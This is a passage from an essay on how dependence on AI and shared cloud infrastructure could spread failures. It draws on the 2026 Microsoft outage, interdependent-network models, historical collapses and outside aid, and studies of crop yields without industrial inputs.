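Microsoft also kept two independent gateway systems of different design, so that services could move if one had problems. About fifteen hours before the outage, its meeting program Teams moved to the gateway that also handled email. Nearly 14 per cent of that gateway's capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. When American traffic peaked, servers began to freeze. Microsoft's system sent their users to servers that still worked, and the extra load froze those too. In less than two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding. Another fault kept the barriers between groups of servers from containing the failure. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives the 80 per cent figure for North America alone, so the worldwide share may have been lower.

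During the Microsoft outage, Downdetector, which collects users' complaints, recorded problems in 74 countries. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that some British hospitals cancelled operations and some staff went back to paper records, and it cites an estimate of about $7 billion in losses. The tools that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models use to read users' Microsoft email returned errors, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. The failure spread from Microsoft to the AI services, and Microsoft said AI had not caused it.

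A normal rescue measure spread the failure, which is worrying for an AI-dependent world. Three AI providers could fail in the same way even if they shared no code. Suppose each can handle 100 units of work and is handling 80. If one fails and its customers switch to the other two, each of those has to handle 120, so they fail too. To survive the loss of one, the three could handle no more than 200 units in total, which would leave a third of their capacity idle in normal times.

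Outages that happen close together are not necessarily part of one cascade. In the same week as Microsoft's failure, a router replacement led US authorities to stop flights across the country, and a hardware fault slowed payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase. CityNews questions whether everything was really breaking at once. If officials were right about the causes, November 2026 resembled Davies's third century on a small scale, with several systems in trouble at the same time for separate reasons.

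### Networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009; published in *Nature* in 2010) uses a mathematical model to show why mutual dependence is more dangerous than it looks. It starts from the example of a power grid and a communications network. The power stations need computers to control them, and the computers need electricity. In the model, each network is a large set of randomly linked nodes, and every node also depends on one partner in the other network.

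The calculation begins by removing some nodes at random from the first network. Their partners in the second network stop working. These losses cut other nodes off from the main body of their network, and any node outside the main body counts as failed. The partners of those nodes then fail, which cuts off more nodes, and the failures continue back and forth between the networks until either the losses stop or no working nodes are left.

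A single random network can hold together as long as its nodes have more than one link each on average. Two interdependent networks need about 2.45. With an average of four, the single network keeps a main body until 75 per cent of its nodes have gone, while the interdependent pair collapses after losing about 39 per cent. The single network's main body shrinks gradually to nothing, but the pair still has about 31 per cent of its nodes working just before the critical point and none after it. An operator watching the pair would see a damaged but working system, and one more small loss could make it collapse.

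Hubs, nodes with very many links, make this worse. They help a single network survive random failures, because most of the nodes that fail are unimportant. But in an interdependent pair of networks, a hub may rely on a node with hardly any links and fail when that node fails. Buldyrev and colleagues find that, among interdependent networks with the same average number of links per node, those whose nodes vary more in their number of links are more fragile.

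*Interdependent networks* (2010) extends the model by letting some nodes work without a partner, as a telephone exchange with its own generator can. Once enough nodes can do so, the sudden collapse becomes a gradual decline. But *The extreme vulnerability of interdependent spatially embedded networks* (2012) finds that when nodes link only to their neighbours in a grid, any dependence between the two networks, however slight, makes the collapse sudden. If every node has a partner, the pair collapses after losing about 17 per cent of its nodes, compared with 41 per cent for a single grid. Power lines and pipes mostly run between neighbouring places, so the 2012 model may be closer to real infrastructure.

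These percentages are not forecasts for an actual grid. The nodes in the models either work or fail completely, and nobody repairs them, runs them on batteries or disconnects a damaged section to save the rest. The models also require two networks that depend on each other, whereas AI now depends on the grid much more than the grid depends on AI. If grid operators came to need AI, a local power failure could stop the AI controlling power somewhere else.

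### What limits the spread

Most outages stay fairly small. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) lists three other major failures of Microsoft's cloud in 2026, each of which affected one American region. In May, for example, lightning disrupted Microsoft's cooling in part of the western United States, and the article does not list customers elsewhere as affected. Operators can also stop a bad change partway through. In February, Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, accidentally withdrew about 1,100 blocks of its customers' internet addresses (Cloudflare, 2026). Its engineers reversed the change when they saw failures, and some customers restored their own service without waiting.

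Separate suppliers can protect a whole country. China largely escaped the CrowdStrike failure because few organisations there used the product. American and Chinese companies now both make capable AI models, which limits how far one company's fault or one government's order can reach. The US government can order Anthropic to switch off Claude, but it cannot switch off Alibaba's Qwen in Hangzhou. Customers are less protected if security rules prevent them from using the other country's models, or if nobody has tested those models for the job. Separate suppliers may also offer little protection if their models go wrong on the same questions.

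An organisation can run a downloadable, or open-weight, model on its own machines, where a supplier's bad update would not reach it. This protects well against a stoppage, provided that the organisation has bought the computers and tested the model beforehand. It does little against a flaw that was in the model from the start. If a thousand hospitals ran local copies of the same model, they would all have the same flaw, and correcting it could take longer than with a central service because each hospital would have to install the correction itself.

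Uneven adoption is probably the strongest limit on how far a failure spreads today. When Microsoft's email failed, the Indian airline IndiGo had trouble answering customers but kept flying, because its flights did not depend on Outlook. Dependence varies across countries as it does within a company, and a district where few clinics use AI loses little directly when AI fails.

This limit would shrink as the world came to depend on AI, because fewer services could manage without it. It also works better against common-mode failures than against cascades. A country whose ports use no AI may still import wheat from a country whose ports cannot run without it. Bronze Age kingdoms that relied on a neighbour's surplus grain had a similar problem, but today the supplier can be on the other side of the world.

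### Less likely but worse

Davies concludes from this history that an integrated world is less likely to collapse completely than an isolated civilisation such as Old Kingdom Egypt, but that a collapse would be far worse. Collapse is less likely because a connected world is richer and more inventive, and because less affected regions can help the others. If it did happen, the failure could reach every region and almost every part of daily life.

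Connecting regions can reduce the average loss from collapse while making it more likely that all of them collapse at once. Imagine ten separate regions, each with a 1 per cent chance of collapse in any year. Now join them into one system that has only a 0.1 per cent chance of collapse in any year, but whose collapse brings down all ten. The average loss falls to a tenth of what it was, from a hundred regional collapses every thousand years to ten. But the chance of losing all ten in the same year rises from one in a hundred billion billion to one in a thousand. Whether the joined system is safer depends on whether one cares more about the average loss or the worst case. People who study civilisational collapse have good reason to care about the worst case, since recovery may have to start from a region that has not collapsed.

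The numbers in the example were chosen so that integration reduces the yearly risk, and Davies has to show that it does so in reality. He cites wars, which he says have become rarer while the largest have become far more destructive, and financial panics, which used to happen about every ten years and now happen less often but do far more damage. These parallels are suggestive, but they are few, and he does not count the wars or panics. The world has been deeply integrated for about 150 years and in his view has had one global crisis in that time, with another perhaps beginning. That is too few to estimate a reliable frequency. He also gives reasons integration might raise the risk: complex systems are prone to cascades, and the pursuit of efficiency removes the spare capacity that would absorb a shock.

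Cloud computing is a more recent test, with mixed results. Control Plane, a company that tracks outages at the largest providers, counted 62 major ones between January 2020 and 10 November 2026. Eighteen were in 2026, compared with an average of about seven a year over the previous six years. On this count, large shared failures are becoming more common. Part of the rise may reflect the industry's growth, and the count doesn't cover how often firms' own computers used to fail. A company with an email server in its basement might have lost its email more often than a Microsoft customer does now, but when that server failed, the company could telephone a supplier whose email still worked.

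Davies adds that even a small yearly risk becomes a near certainty if repeated for long enough. If the chance of an event is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A yearly chance of 0.1 per cent becomes about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over a thousand years. Davies puts the yearly chance of a natural pandemic as bad as the Black Death at about 0.3 per cent, or 26 per cent over a century.

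The mathematics is right, but it depends on the yearly chance staying above some fixed level. If a risk starts at 0.1 per cent a year and people halve it every decade, the chance that the event ever happens stays below 2 per cent. If the risk instead doubles every decade, because more services come to share the same few suppliers, the total chance passes a quarter within fifty years. Cumulative probability is therefore a good reason to reduce even a small risk, but it does not make a global collapse inevitable. Davies himself recommends spare capacity and more decentralised institutions, both of which could lower the yearly chance. For AI, that would mean suppliers that do not all rent from the same cloud companies, and enough idle capacity to take on a failed rival's customers.

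## Whether anyone is left outside to help

A society that has lost its officials, traders or scribes can recover sooner if a neighbour still has some. After most premodern collapses, such a neighbour existed. Whether an AI-dependent world would have one depends on how evenly the damage falls, and on what the least damaged places could do for the rest.

### What outsiders did in the past

In some premodern collapses, outsiders took people in. While the southern Maya cities emptied, Chichén Itzá and other cities in northern Yucatán grew, and Tainter allows that some of the missing southerners may have moved to the edges of the Maya region. Egypt took in some of the Sea Peoples after fighting them. The pharaoh Ramesses III claimed to have settled his captives in strongholds and given them clothing and grain. He was boasting, but Egypt still had granaries and officials to run them.

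The Phoenician cities kept trading. In HuffPost's *Eric H. Cline, historiador, sobre el colapso de la civilización*, Cline says that the Canaanites recovered quickly and became the Phoenicians. In an Egyptian story set around 1075 BCE, about a century after the Hittite Empire fell, an official named Wenamun goes to the Phoenician port of Byblos for cedar. The prince refuses to give it away, so Egypt trades gold, silver, linen and papyrus for it. Scholars disagree about whether the voyage happened, but the author evidently expected readers to find such a deal believable.

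Outsiders also preserved writing and technique. The Greeks lost writing along with their palaces and went without it for about four centuries, until they adapted the Phoenician alphabet around 800 BCE. Assyria, in northern Mesopotamia, lost much of its territory after the Bronze Age, but its scribes kept copying texts in cuneiform. The Eastern Roman Empire preserved Roman law. Lawyers working for the emperor Justinian compiled it around 530, and scholars in Bologna began studying their compilation more than five centuries later. Unlike food, knowledge can still be useful when it arrives centuries late.

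Some outsiders took over the failing society. War, plague and the cold years after 536 had worn down the Eastern Roman and Persian empires. Starting in the 630s, Arab armies took Syria and Egypt from the Romans, and by 651 they had conquered Persia. Davies credits the Arabs with reviving the complex societies of the Middle East and Iran. They succeeded partly because they kept much of what they found. For about sixty years, clerks who already knew how to run the tax offices went on keeping the registers in Greek and Persian, so the conquerors didn't need to know how to do it themselves.

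Other interventions did great damage. Justinian, whose lawyers preserved Roman law, also sent an army in 535 to take Italy from the Goths. The war lasted nearly twenty years, during which Rome changed hands several times, and it left Italy much poorer. Assyria also came to the former Hittite lands as a conqueror, annexing Carchemish, the leading city among the small states that had grown up there, in 717 BCE, more than four centuries after the Hittite Empire fell.

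Help could also be too small. In the late thirteenth century BCE, the pharaoh Merneptah recorded that he had sent grain by ship to keep the Hittites' land alive, but their empire fell within a few decades.

### Neighbours as protection, and neighbours that fall together

Tainter argues that a society can collapse only where nobody is strong enough and close enough to take it over. He uses the term peer polities for neighbouring societies of similar complexity that trade, compete and fight. If one weakens, another expands into its territory and goes on governing and taxing the people there. The Eastern Roman and Ottoman empires both shrank for centuries without collapsing in his sense, because rivals took over the territory they lost. Western Europe in the fifth century had no such rival nearby, so its government could fall to a much simpler level.

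Tainter argues that the Mycenaean palace states and the Maya cities collapsed, even though they had many neighbours of their own kind, because competition trapped all of them. None of them could spend less on war and organisation without inviting an attack, so they all kept up this spending until they were exhausted at about the same time. Egypt had survived but was unable to take over Greece.

Tainter calls the modern world "full" because complex states now occupy nearly all the land. If a state fails today, a neighbour will absorb it, a great power or an international lender will rescue it, or its own people will bear whatever burden is needed to keep it going. He concludes that no country can collapse alone any more: "Collapse, if and when it comes again, will this time be global."

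It can be true both that neighbours protect a society from collapse and that they will one day all collapse together. Neighbours can rescue one another as long as they get into trouble at different times, but if the same trouble reaches all of them at once, nobody is left to do the rescuing. The rescues may even bring a general collapse closer, since each one, Tainter thinks, lowers the return that the whole world gets on its investment in complexity.

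Davies attributes to Tainter the more hopeful view that the less damaged parts of the world would restore the rest even after a global crisis. In his 1988 book, however, Tainter forecasts that world civilisation will disintegrate as a whole. Davies is not sure of the hopeful view, and adds that a severe enough global collapse would leave no region with the technology to restore an advanced civilisation elsewhere.

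The rule about neighbours is partly a matter of definition, because Tainter classes a takeover by a neighbour as something other than collapse, such as a change of regime. A takeover may also do little for the people who live through it. If a conqueror kept the tax offices open while half a province starved, that would not count as a collapse under his definition. States can also fail without being absorbed. Somalia's central government fell in 1991, three years after Tainter's book came out, and no neighbour annexed the country.

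The forecast of a global collapse assumes slow exhaustion, whereas a shared AI failure could stop services in fifty countries that had been rich and at peace the day before. They would still have their engineers, savings and machines, so they could recover much more easily than a worn-out Maya city. But competition could leave no country outside the failure to help. Tainter argues that no country can choose a simpler economy on its own, because it would lose military strength relative to its rivals. If governments came to think about AI in the same way, each would adopt it because the others had, and the countries that might have stood outside a failure would depend on the same technology as everyone else.

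### The United States after 1945

The wars and depression of 1914 to 1945, which Davies considers the first truly global crisis, still left the United States able to help other countries. The Depression hit the United States hard, leaving about a quarter of its workers without a job in 1933, though Davies says China, India and Africa suffered even more. By 1945, much of Europe and East Asia lay in ruins, but American factories were intact and producing more than ever. Under the Marshall Plan, the United States gave Western Europe about $13 billion between 1948 and 1952.

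A helper can therefore be part of the system that fails, as long as it suffers less damage than the others. Anyone who argues that nobody could help after a worldwide breakdown must also show that the damage would be fairly even.

The timing is less encouraging, because a country may be able to help for years before it is willing to. During the Depression, according to Davies, countries tried to save themselves by partly withdrawing from the world economy, which made the crisis worse. The United States raised its tariffs in 1930. The Marshall Plan came after a thirty-year crisis in which tens of millions died.

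The aid was also fairly small, at less than 3 per cent of the recipients' combined national income. It achieved a lot because Europe still had people who knew how to run railways and steelworks, and they mostly lacked food, fuel, machinery and the dollars to buy them. The Arab conquerors had a similar advantage when they found the Persian clerks still at work. The same aid would have achieved much less if Europeans had forgotten how to run a railway, so the loss of skills in an AI-dependent world could make help less effective.

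In 1945, the United States had the most to give and was among the least damaged countries. Its mainland had escaped the bombing because it was far from the fighting, but distance would not protect a country from a software fault. The richest country might be one of the worst affected by an AI failure, because it had handed more of its work to AI than any other country.

In the forum post *A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*, Davidmanheim (2020) treats post-war Europe and the former Soviet bloc as local collapses that the wider world economy absorbed. He argues that a global collapse would plausibly leave no outsiders to do this. A commenter, MichaelA, replied that outsiders had also raided and weakened past states, so a world without them might collapse less often. This is a fair point about invaders from outside the system, but it is less reassuring about a worldwide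 breakdown, which could leave nobody able to help while many states still had armies.

### Regions that use little AI

People in places that use little AI would lose little directly when it failed, but they might not have much to give. A helper can give away only what remains after the failure, once its own people have what they need. Using the measure of dependence introduced earlier:

surplus = normal output × (1 − dependence) − own needs

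Suppose a rich country produces 100 units per person, needs 30 and depends on AI for 40 per cent of its output. After the failure it produces 60 and can spare 30. A poor country produces 12 units per person, needs 10 and depends on AI for only 5 per cent of its output. After the failure it produces 11.4 and can spare 1.4. The rich country has lost far more, yet it can give about twenty times as much per person. It would have less to spare than the poor country only if it depended on AI for more than about 69 per cent of its output.

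The figures are invented, and in reality one kind of output cannot always replace another. A rich country with full warehouses can't send anything abroad if its ports have stopped. But the example shows why a region's low dependence on AI is a bad guide to whether it could help. Regions often use little AI because they are short of electricity, computers and money, which they would also need to help others. A rich country that used a lot of AI from separate suppliers might be better placed to help, because it could still be running when others had stopped.

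### Islands that might keep going

Researchers have also looked for places where a complex society might survive if most of the world lost its own. Earlier writers called these places "lifeboats", and several who considered a much hotter climate repeatedly chose New Zealand, Scandinavia and the British Isles. King and Jones (2021), in *An Analysis of the Potential for the Formation of ‘Nodes of Persisting Complexity’*, avoid the term because of its possible links with nationalism and immigration controls. They suppose that complexity falls sharply worldwide, without settling on a cause, and ask which countries would start from the best position.

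They began with the top 20 countries in the Notre Dame Global Adaptation Index, which ranks countries by their vulnerability to climate change and their readiness to adapt. They then scored each country from 1 to 5 on three criteria:

- **Carrying capacity:** how much farmland it has per person, compared with what a subsistence diet requires.
- **Isolation:** how far it is from large populations that a disaster might displace.
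- **Self-sufficiency:** how much energy and manufacturing it has of its own.

Five countries scored more than 10 in total. For the final rating, King and Jones divided each total by the country's rank in the climate index.

| Country | Carrying capacity | Isolation | Self-sufficiency | Total | Climate index rank | Final rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 5 | 5 | 3 | 13 | 2 | 6.5 |
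| Iceland | 4 | 5 | 2 | 11 | 9 | 1.2 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 11 | 1.0 |
| Australia | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 13 | 1.0 |
| Ireland | 5 | 5 | 2 | 12 | 20 | 0.6 |

New Zealand has the advantages of a small population (about five million), plenty of farmland, and abundant hydroelectric and geothermal power. But its large lead comes mostly from dividing each country's total score by its rank in the climate index. Australia has the same total of 13 but less than a sixth of New Zealand's rating. Norway ranks first in the climate index but missed the shortlist because it scored only 9. If it had been included, its rating would have been 9.0, well above New Zealand's. King and Jones call their analysis simple and superficial, and the shortlist is more informative than the order within it.

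King and Jones also generously assume that each country could keep its electricity grid working to some degree with parts made at home, and that farmers could manage without imported fertiliser and machinery. They are less optimistic about transport, and assume there would be little liquid fuel for lorries or aircraft.

None of the scores measures dependence on AI. Information and communications infrastructure even raises a country's score on the climate index, as King and Jones's appendix shows. If New Zealand's dams, dairies and ports came to need foreign AI, the country would keep its top scores for farmland and isolation but might break down along with other countries.

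The isolation that makes a country a good refuge can also make it less able to help others. King and Jones give points for isolation because it keeps displaced people away, but the Phoenician cities and northern Yucatán were useful partly because other people could reach them. Germany gets the top score for self-sufficiency but the lowest for isolation, because it is in the middle of Europe. That would make it more useful than Iceland to a neighbour in trouble. The five shortlisted countries have about 102 million people, a little over 1 per cent of humanity. If fuel for shipping were scarce too, they could do little for everyone else in the first months. They might be more like Assyria, which preserved skills that others could learn later, than like the United States in 1945.

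### Institutions that can still work without AI

Help could also come from organisations inside an affected country that had kept up older methods. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but it started again in 2015, partly because an enemy might disrupt satellite navigation. As a similar precaution, a port could keep human planners and a hospital could keep practising with paper records.

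Such a port could handle its own ships and a few of its neighbours', but it would soon be full. It could do more by sending its planners to teach people elsewhere. If ten planners each trained two people every fortnight, and everyone they trained did the same, there would be 810 planners after eight weeks. That is optimistic, and some jobs take years to learn, but people keep a skill when they share it, unlike grain.

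Teaching would help most after a stoppage, when equipment such as cranes is intact and people only need to learn to run it without AI. It would help much less if the breakdown had destroyed equipment. The teachers would also need to know the job they were teaching. A farmer who has never used AI can't show a grid operator how to balance electricity supply and demand by hand.

The best helpers would be people who work with the same machines as everyone else but can run them without AI. Unlike many people in poor regions or on remote islands, they would both depend little on AI and be able to help. Firms save money by letting these workers go, so a government that wanted them available in an emergency would probably have to pay for them in advance, as it pays for a fire brigade.

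## Whether people can feed themselves

Without outside help, people would have to live on what they could grow, store and move themselves. Most premodern people farmed, so when a state fell they could keep eating from the same fields and no longer had to hand over a share of the grain as tax. Some scholars therefore argue that ordinary people often gained from a collapse.

### Who gained when a state fell

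The political scientist James C. Scott made the best-known case for this in *Against the Grain* (2017), a history of the earliest states. These states depended on grain because tax collectors could see it ripening, measure it and carry it away. LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2017) summarises his evidence that relying on grain was bad for people. Skeletons suggest that grain farmers were smaller and worse nourished than hunter-gatherers, and that the women were more often anaemic. Many people left early states when they could, to escape taxes, conscription and epidemics, according to Scott in a passage quoted in Reason's *Statist Just-So Stories*. In Aeon, Kemp applies the argument to Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, where the end of the state freed peasants from heavy taxes, long hours in the fields and slavery.

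Scott also claims, more cautiously, that a collapse does not necessarily mean fewer people in the region or worse health, and may bring an improvement (quoted in Callahan 2018, *The "collapse" of early states*). That is hard to dispute, but showing that people usually gained requires comparing the same population before and after the collapse. Hunter-gatherers are the wrong comparison if most people kept farming after their rulers had gone.

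In *The rewards of ruin*, Kemp compares skeletons from before and after societies collapsed. Children who are often hungry or ill grow less, so adult height is a rough measure of childhood nutrition and health. After the Bronze Age kingdoms fell, men across the eastern Mediterranean became taller. Romans were about 8 centimetres shorter than they would have been if an earlier upward trend in Italy had continued. After the western empire fell, skeletons across continental Europe were taller, with less tooth decay and fewer signs of disease and injury.

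Kemp gives several reasons. Farmers kept the grain they would have paid in tax, and they could raise more animals instead of growing tax crops. People left crowded cities, so infections spread less. Where many people had died, employers had to offer the remaining workers more.

The historian Bret Devereaux takes the opposite view of Rome in ACOUP's *Collections* (2022), arguing that city people did not just move to the land. If they had, the countryside should have filled up, but archaeologists find far fewer rural sites in most of the western empire, in many places less than half as many. He cites a survey near Rome, reported in Bryan Ward-Perkins's *The Fall of Rome*, in which the number of sites fell by three-quarters. Later villagers built in wood and used less pottery, which makes their homes harder to find, but Devereaux thinks the drop is too large and consistent for that to explain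 it all. By one estimate he gives, Italy did not regain its second-century population until about 1250.

The missing pottery is also a sign that living standards fell. Ward-Perkins argues that even fairly poor households had well-made pots and tiled roofs under the empire, and that such comforts were rare for centuries afterwards. Devereaux concludes that output per person fell, so the same land could support fewer people.

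He first supported this with a graph in which thigh bones became much shorter in the fifth century, but he later added a correction because a larger study had found the reverse. *Health and wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019) used bones from more than 10,000 adults born between 500 BCE and 750 CE. Its measure of bodily health, based on the length of arm and leg bones, was lowest in the late first century CE, when the empire was near its richest and most crowded. It then rose, slowly at first and much faster from the fifth century. By contrast, meat-eating, housing and household goods improved as the empire grew and declined with it.

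Jongman and colleagues think people most likely grew taller after Rome fell because they caught fewer diseases. Large cities and busy sea routes spread infections, and a child fighting off an infection grows less even on a good diet. If they are right, lower taxes contributed less to the increase in height than the decline in disease did.

The bones could also be misleading. For much of the period when Rome was rising, many Romans cremated their dead, perhaps the rich more than the poor, so the surviving skeletons may overrepresent the poor. Jongman and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole trend, while Devereaux thinks it might undermine the data. Britain also complicates the trend. The University of Oxford's *Highs and lows of an Englishman’s average height over 2000 years* reports that men's average height there rose from 167 to 170 centimetres under Roman rule, but Jongman and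 colleagues note that the study has only three data points for the Roman period.

Even perfect data on height would leave out some of the people who lost most. Suppose ten families farm land that can properly feed only eight. Two families die in a famine, and the children of the other eight grow up taller. Adult skeletons from before and after the famine would show an improvement. Because of this survivor effect, which Kemp acknowledges, better health after a collapse does not show that the collapse was good for the people who went through it.

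A farmer could benefit from the end of a grain tax in a way that someone who bought bread could not. The city of Rome had about a million people at its height and relied on grain from overseas, some of which the state gave away. According to Kemp, the city shrank to around 30,000, and much of the population left after the free grain stopped. They could move to the countryside, where about 90 per cent of the empire's people lived even at its height.

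Kemp does not expect a modern collapse to be so mild. Under his "Somalia-Denmark rule", a collapse does more harm the more a state helps its people and the more they rely on it. After Somalia's government collapsed in 1991, infant mortality and extreme poverty fell faster there than in neighbouring countries, but he would not expect the same if Denmark's government collapsed.

### How many people the countryside could take in

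A much smaller share of people now live in the countryside. According to UN DESA's *World Urbanization Prospects 2025* (2025), 45 per cent of people live in cities, 36 per cent in towns and 19 per cent in rural areas, so 81 per cent are urban. By countries' own definitions, only 58 per cent are urban, because many places the UN counts as towns are officially rural, particularly in sub-Saharan Africa and Central and Southern Asia.

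Suppose everyone in towns and cities had to move to the countryside. When a tenth of people were urban, there were nine rural people for every newcomer. If *u* is the urban share, then:

newcomers for each person already there = *u* ÷ (1 − *u*)

The same formula works for the share of workers who do not farm, assuming farmers and other workers have families of the same size. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization estimates that about 26 per cent of the world's workers are in farming, forestry or fishing.

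| Who would have to move | Share of people | Newcomers for each person already there |
|---|---|---|
| Urban people in a typical premodern society | 10% | 0.1 |
| Urban people in 2025, by national definitions | 58% | 1.4 |
| City and town dwellers in 2025, by the UN's common definition | 81% | 4.3 |
| Workers outside farming and their families | about 74% | about 2.8 |

The figure of 4.3 exaggerates the problem, because many town dwellers farm. The UN's method can count a settlement as a town with as few as 300 people per square kilometre, or a third of a hectare each. That is more than the world's cropland per person, which is about a fifth of a hectare, so a "town" may be a crowded farming district. The share of workers in farming is therefore a better guide, but the global share is an average of very different countries. Each farm worker would have to take in one or two other workers in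 India, where over two-fifths of workers farm, but about fifty in the United States, where fewer than 2 per cent do.

These ratios do not show how many people would go hungry. Farmers already grow enough for everyone, and taking grain to a city by lorry is far easier than having its people walk to the farms. A farmer who had to take in fifty people might still have plenty of wheat. City people would have to move to the countryside only if food could not reach the cities for a long time, or if farms suddenly needed many more workers.

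Extra workers would also be less useful than they once were. A newcomer to a medieval village could pick up a hoe or a sickle, but few modern farms own sickles. Even with sickles, it would take about 200 people to replace one large combine harvester, which can cut about 40 hectares of wheat in a day, while a worker with a sickle might cut a fifth of a hectare.

### What a harvest needs

Modern harvests depend on supplies that farms cannot make. Factories use natural gas to turn nitrogen from the air into fertiliser, and Jan Willem Erisman and colleagues estimated in 2008 that this fertiliser fed almost half of humanity. Tractors and harvesters need diesel. Pesticides protect crops from insects, weeds and fungi. Farmers irrigate about a fifth of the world's cultivated land, but that land produces around 40 per cent of the world's food, and electric or diesel pumps supply much of the water.

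*The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates how harvests would change without these supplies. Its scenario is a global catastrophic infrastructure loss, in which electricity and industry fail across much of the world after, for example, a severe solar storm or coordinated cyberattacks. It covers wheat, rice, maize and soybeans, which together provide 57 per cent of the calories in the human diet.

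Their method was to compare places. They divided the world's farmland into a grid of cells, each up to about nine kilometres across, and recorded the yield in each cell along with its nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. A statistical model then estimated how yield varies with each of these. It has the form:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + βₚ*x*ₚ

Each *x* is one of the conditions, such as kilograms of nitrogen per hectare, and each β measures the strength of its effect. Because the model adds effects on a logarithmic scale, the losses multiply. If losing irrigation cut a yield by 40 per cent and losing machinery cut it by 20 per cent, losing both would leave 0.6 × 0.8, or 48 per cent, of the original yield. Moersdorf and colleagues fitted the model to 80 per cent of the cells and checked it against the rest.

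They then changed the inputs in two steps. In the first year, farmers still have fuel, since world diesel stocks would cover about a year of farm work. Pumps that need electricity or diesel stop. Fertiliser and pesticide factories have closed, leaving stocks equal to about a tenth of normal use. People slaughter most of their animals for food and keep cattle mainly to pull ploughs.

From the second year on, there is no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide. The only added nitrogen comes from the manure of working cattle, with one animal for every five hectares. Each animal produces about 40 kilograms of nitrogen a year, so each hectare gets about 8 kilograms, whereas intensive wheat farms in Europe often apply well over 100. Moersdorf and colleagues assume throughout that people can still transport some food and farm supplies.

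| Crop | Loss of yield in the first year | Loss of yield from the second year |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

Soybeans do well at first because they can take nitrogen from the air, but their yields fall sharply when the machines stop. The losses are largest where farming is most industrial. In North America and Oceania, yields fall by about 30 per cent in the first year and 48 per cent afterwards. In Europe and South America, the figures are about 25 and 44 per cent, and parts of central Europe lose as much as 75 per cent. Losses over the two phases average 32 per cent in Asia and 26 per cent in Africa, and differ little from one phase to the next.

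The real losses would probably be worse, because Moersdorf and colleagues lacked global data on seeds, tools, draught animals and farmers' skills, and shortages of most of these would reduce harvests further. For instance, many maize farmers buy new hybrid seed every year, and seed saved from those plants may do poorly. The comparison between places probably understates the losses too, because a farmer in Kenya who uses no fertiliser knows how to farm without it, while a farmer in Iowa who suddenly lost it would not.

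The model leaves out, for example, the equipment and skills needed to farm with cattle. The four crops cover roughly 700 million hectares, which would need about 140 million working animals. The world had more than enough cattle in 2014, at 1.44 billion, but few farmers in industrial countries have yokes or know how to train an ox.

The model also oddly predicts that rice yields rise by more than 10 per cent when farmers stop using pesticides, which Moersdorf and colleagues suspect comes from faulty data. It overestimates yields where they are already very low, so it may understate the risk to African farms. *Simulating Potential Yield If Industry Is Disabled* (Mörsdorf 2021), an earlier version, put the later losses at 34 to 43 per cent, while older research based on preindustrial yields suggested a fall of 60 per cent. A range of about 35 to 60 per cent summarises the evidence better than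 any single figure.

Whether there was enough food could depend on where in that range the losses fell. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55 per cent of the calories in the world's crops. Animals eat 36 per cent, and the other 9 per cent goes into biofuel and other products. If harvests fell by 45 per cent and people ate everything that was left, they would have as many crop calories as they eat now, though very little meat or milk. Whether people starved would then depend mostly on who got the food. If harvests fell by 60 per cent, people would be more than a quarter short even if they ate the whole crop.

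### Countries that buy their food

In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) modelled how these losses would affect trade. They started with countries' 2022 trade in the same four crops and cut each country's exports in proportion to its yield loss in the years after stocks run out. Most countries lost between 25 and 50 per cent of their food imports. In the same model, most countries lost at least half of their imports after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan that dimmed the sun, because it hit the main exporters especially hard.

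Jehn and colleagues' result for the loss of industry looks optimistic. Their model assumes that each country keeps exporting the same share of its harvest. If a country harvests 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30, then after a 30 per cent fall in yield it still exports 21 tonnes and leaves its own people with 49. A real government would be tempted to ban exports and keep all 70 tonnes. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that such bans could spread as each government tried to protect its own supply. Jehn and colleagues also leave out damage to the rest of industry, including ports and ships.

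An African city that relies on imported wheat could lose most of its bread to a poor harvest or an export ban in Europe, even if African farms lost relatively little.

### What an AI failure would interrupt

All these estimates start with a worldwide loss of electricity and industry, which an AI failure alone would not cause. Such a failure would interrupt some steps in the food supply much sooner than others.

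Field work would probably hold up best. In May 2024, in the middle of planting season, a solar storm disrupted the satellite signals that steer many American tractors. Some farmers stopped planting because rows planted by eye would not match the paths their guided machines would follow later. They lost working hours, but their tractors still ran. A farm that had replaced its drivers with autonomous machines would be in more trouble because it would have nobody to take over the driving.

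Fertiliser plants, refineries and water systems affect harvests less directly. If their operators could no longer run them safely without AI, a long stoppage would cause the same shortages that Moersdorf and colleagues describe, one input at a time. The harm would depend heavily on timing. Closing a fertiliser plant for a month could reduce the harvest if it happened just before planting, but might do little harm just after.

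Trouble would come much sooner between the farm and the shop. In June 2025, a cyberattack led United Natural Foods, a large American distributor, to shut down its computer systems. Gaps appeared on the shelves of Whole Foods and other supermarkets, although farmers had grown the food and much of it was sitting in warehouses. The company filled some orders by hand during the roughly three weeks it took to restore its main systems. Working by hand might be harder for an AI-dependent distributor if software had been deciding what to send where and few employees had ever done it.

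In the catastrophe that Moersdorf and colleagues modelled, harvests shrink while some transport continues. An AI failure could instead begin with a normal harvest stuck in silos and warehouses. City people would then do better to stay where they were and help get deliveries moving than to leave for the countryside.

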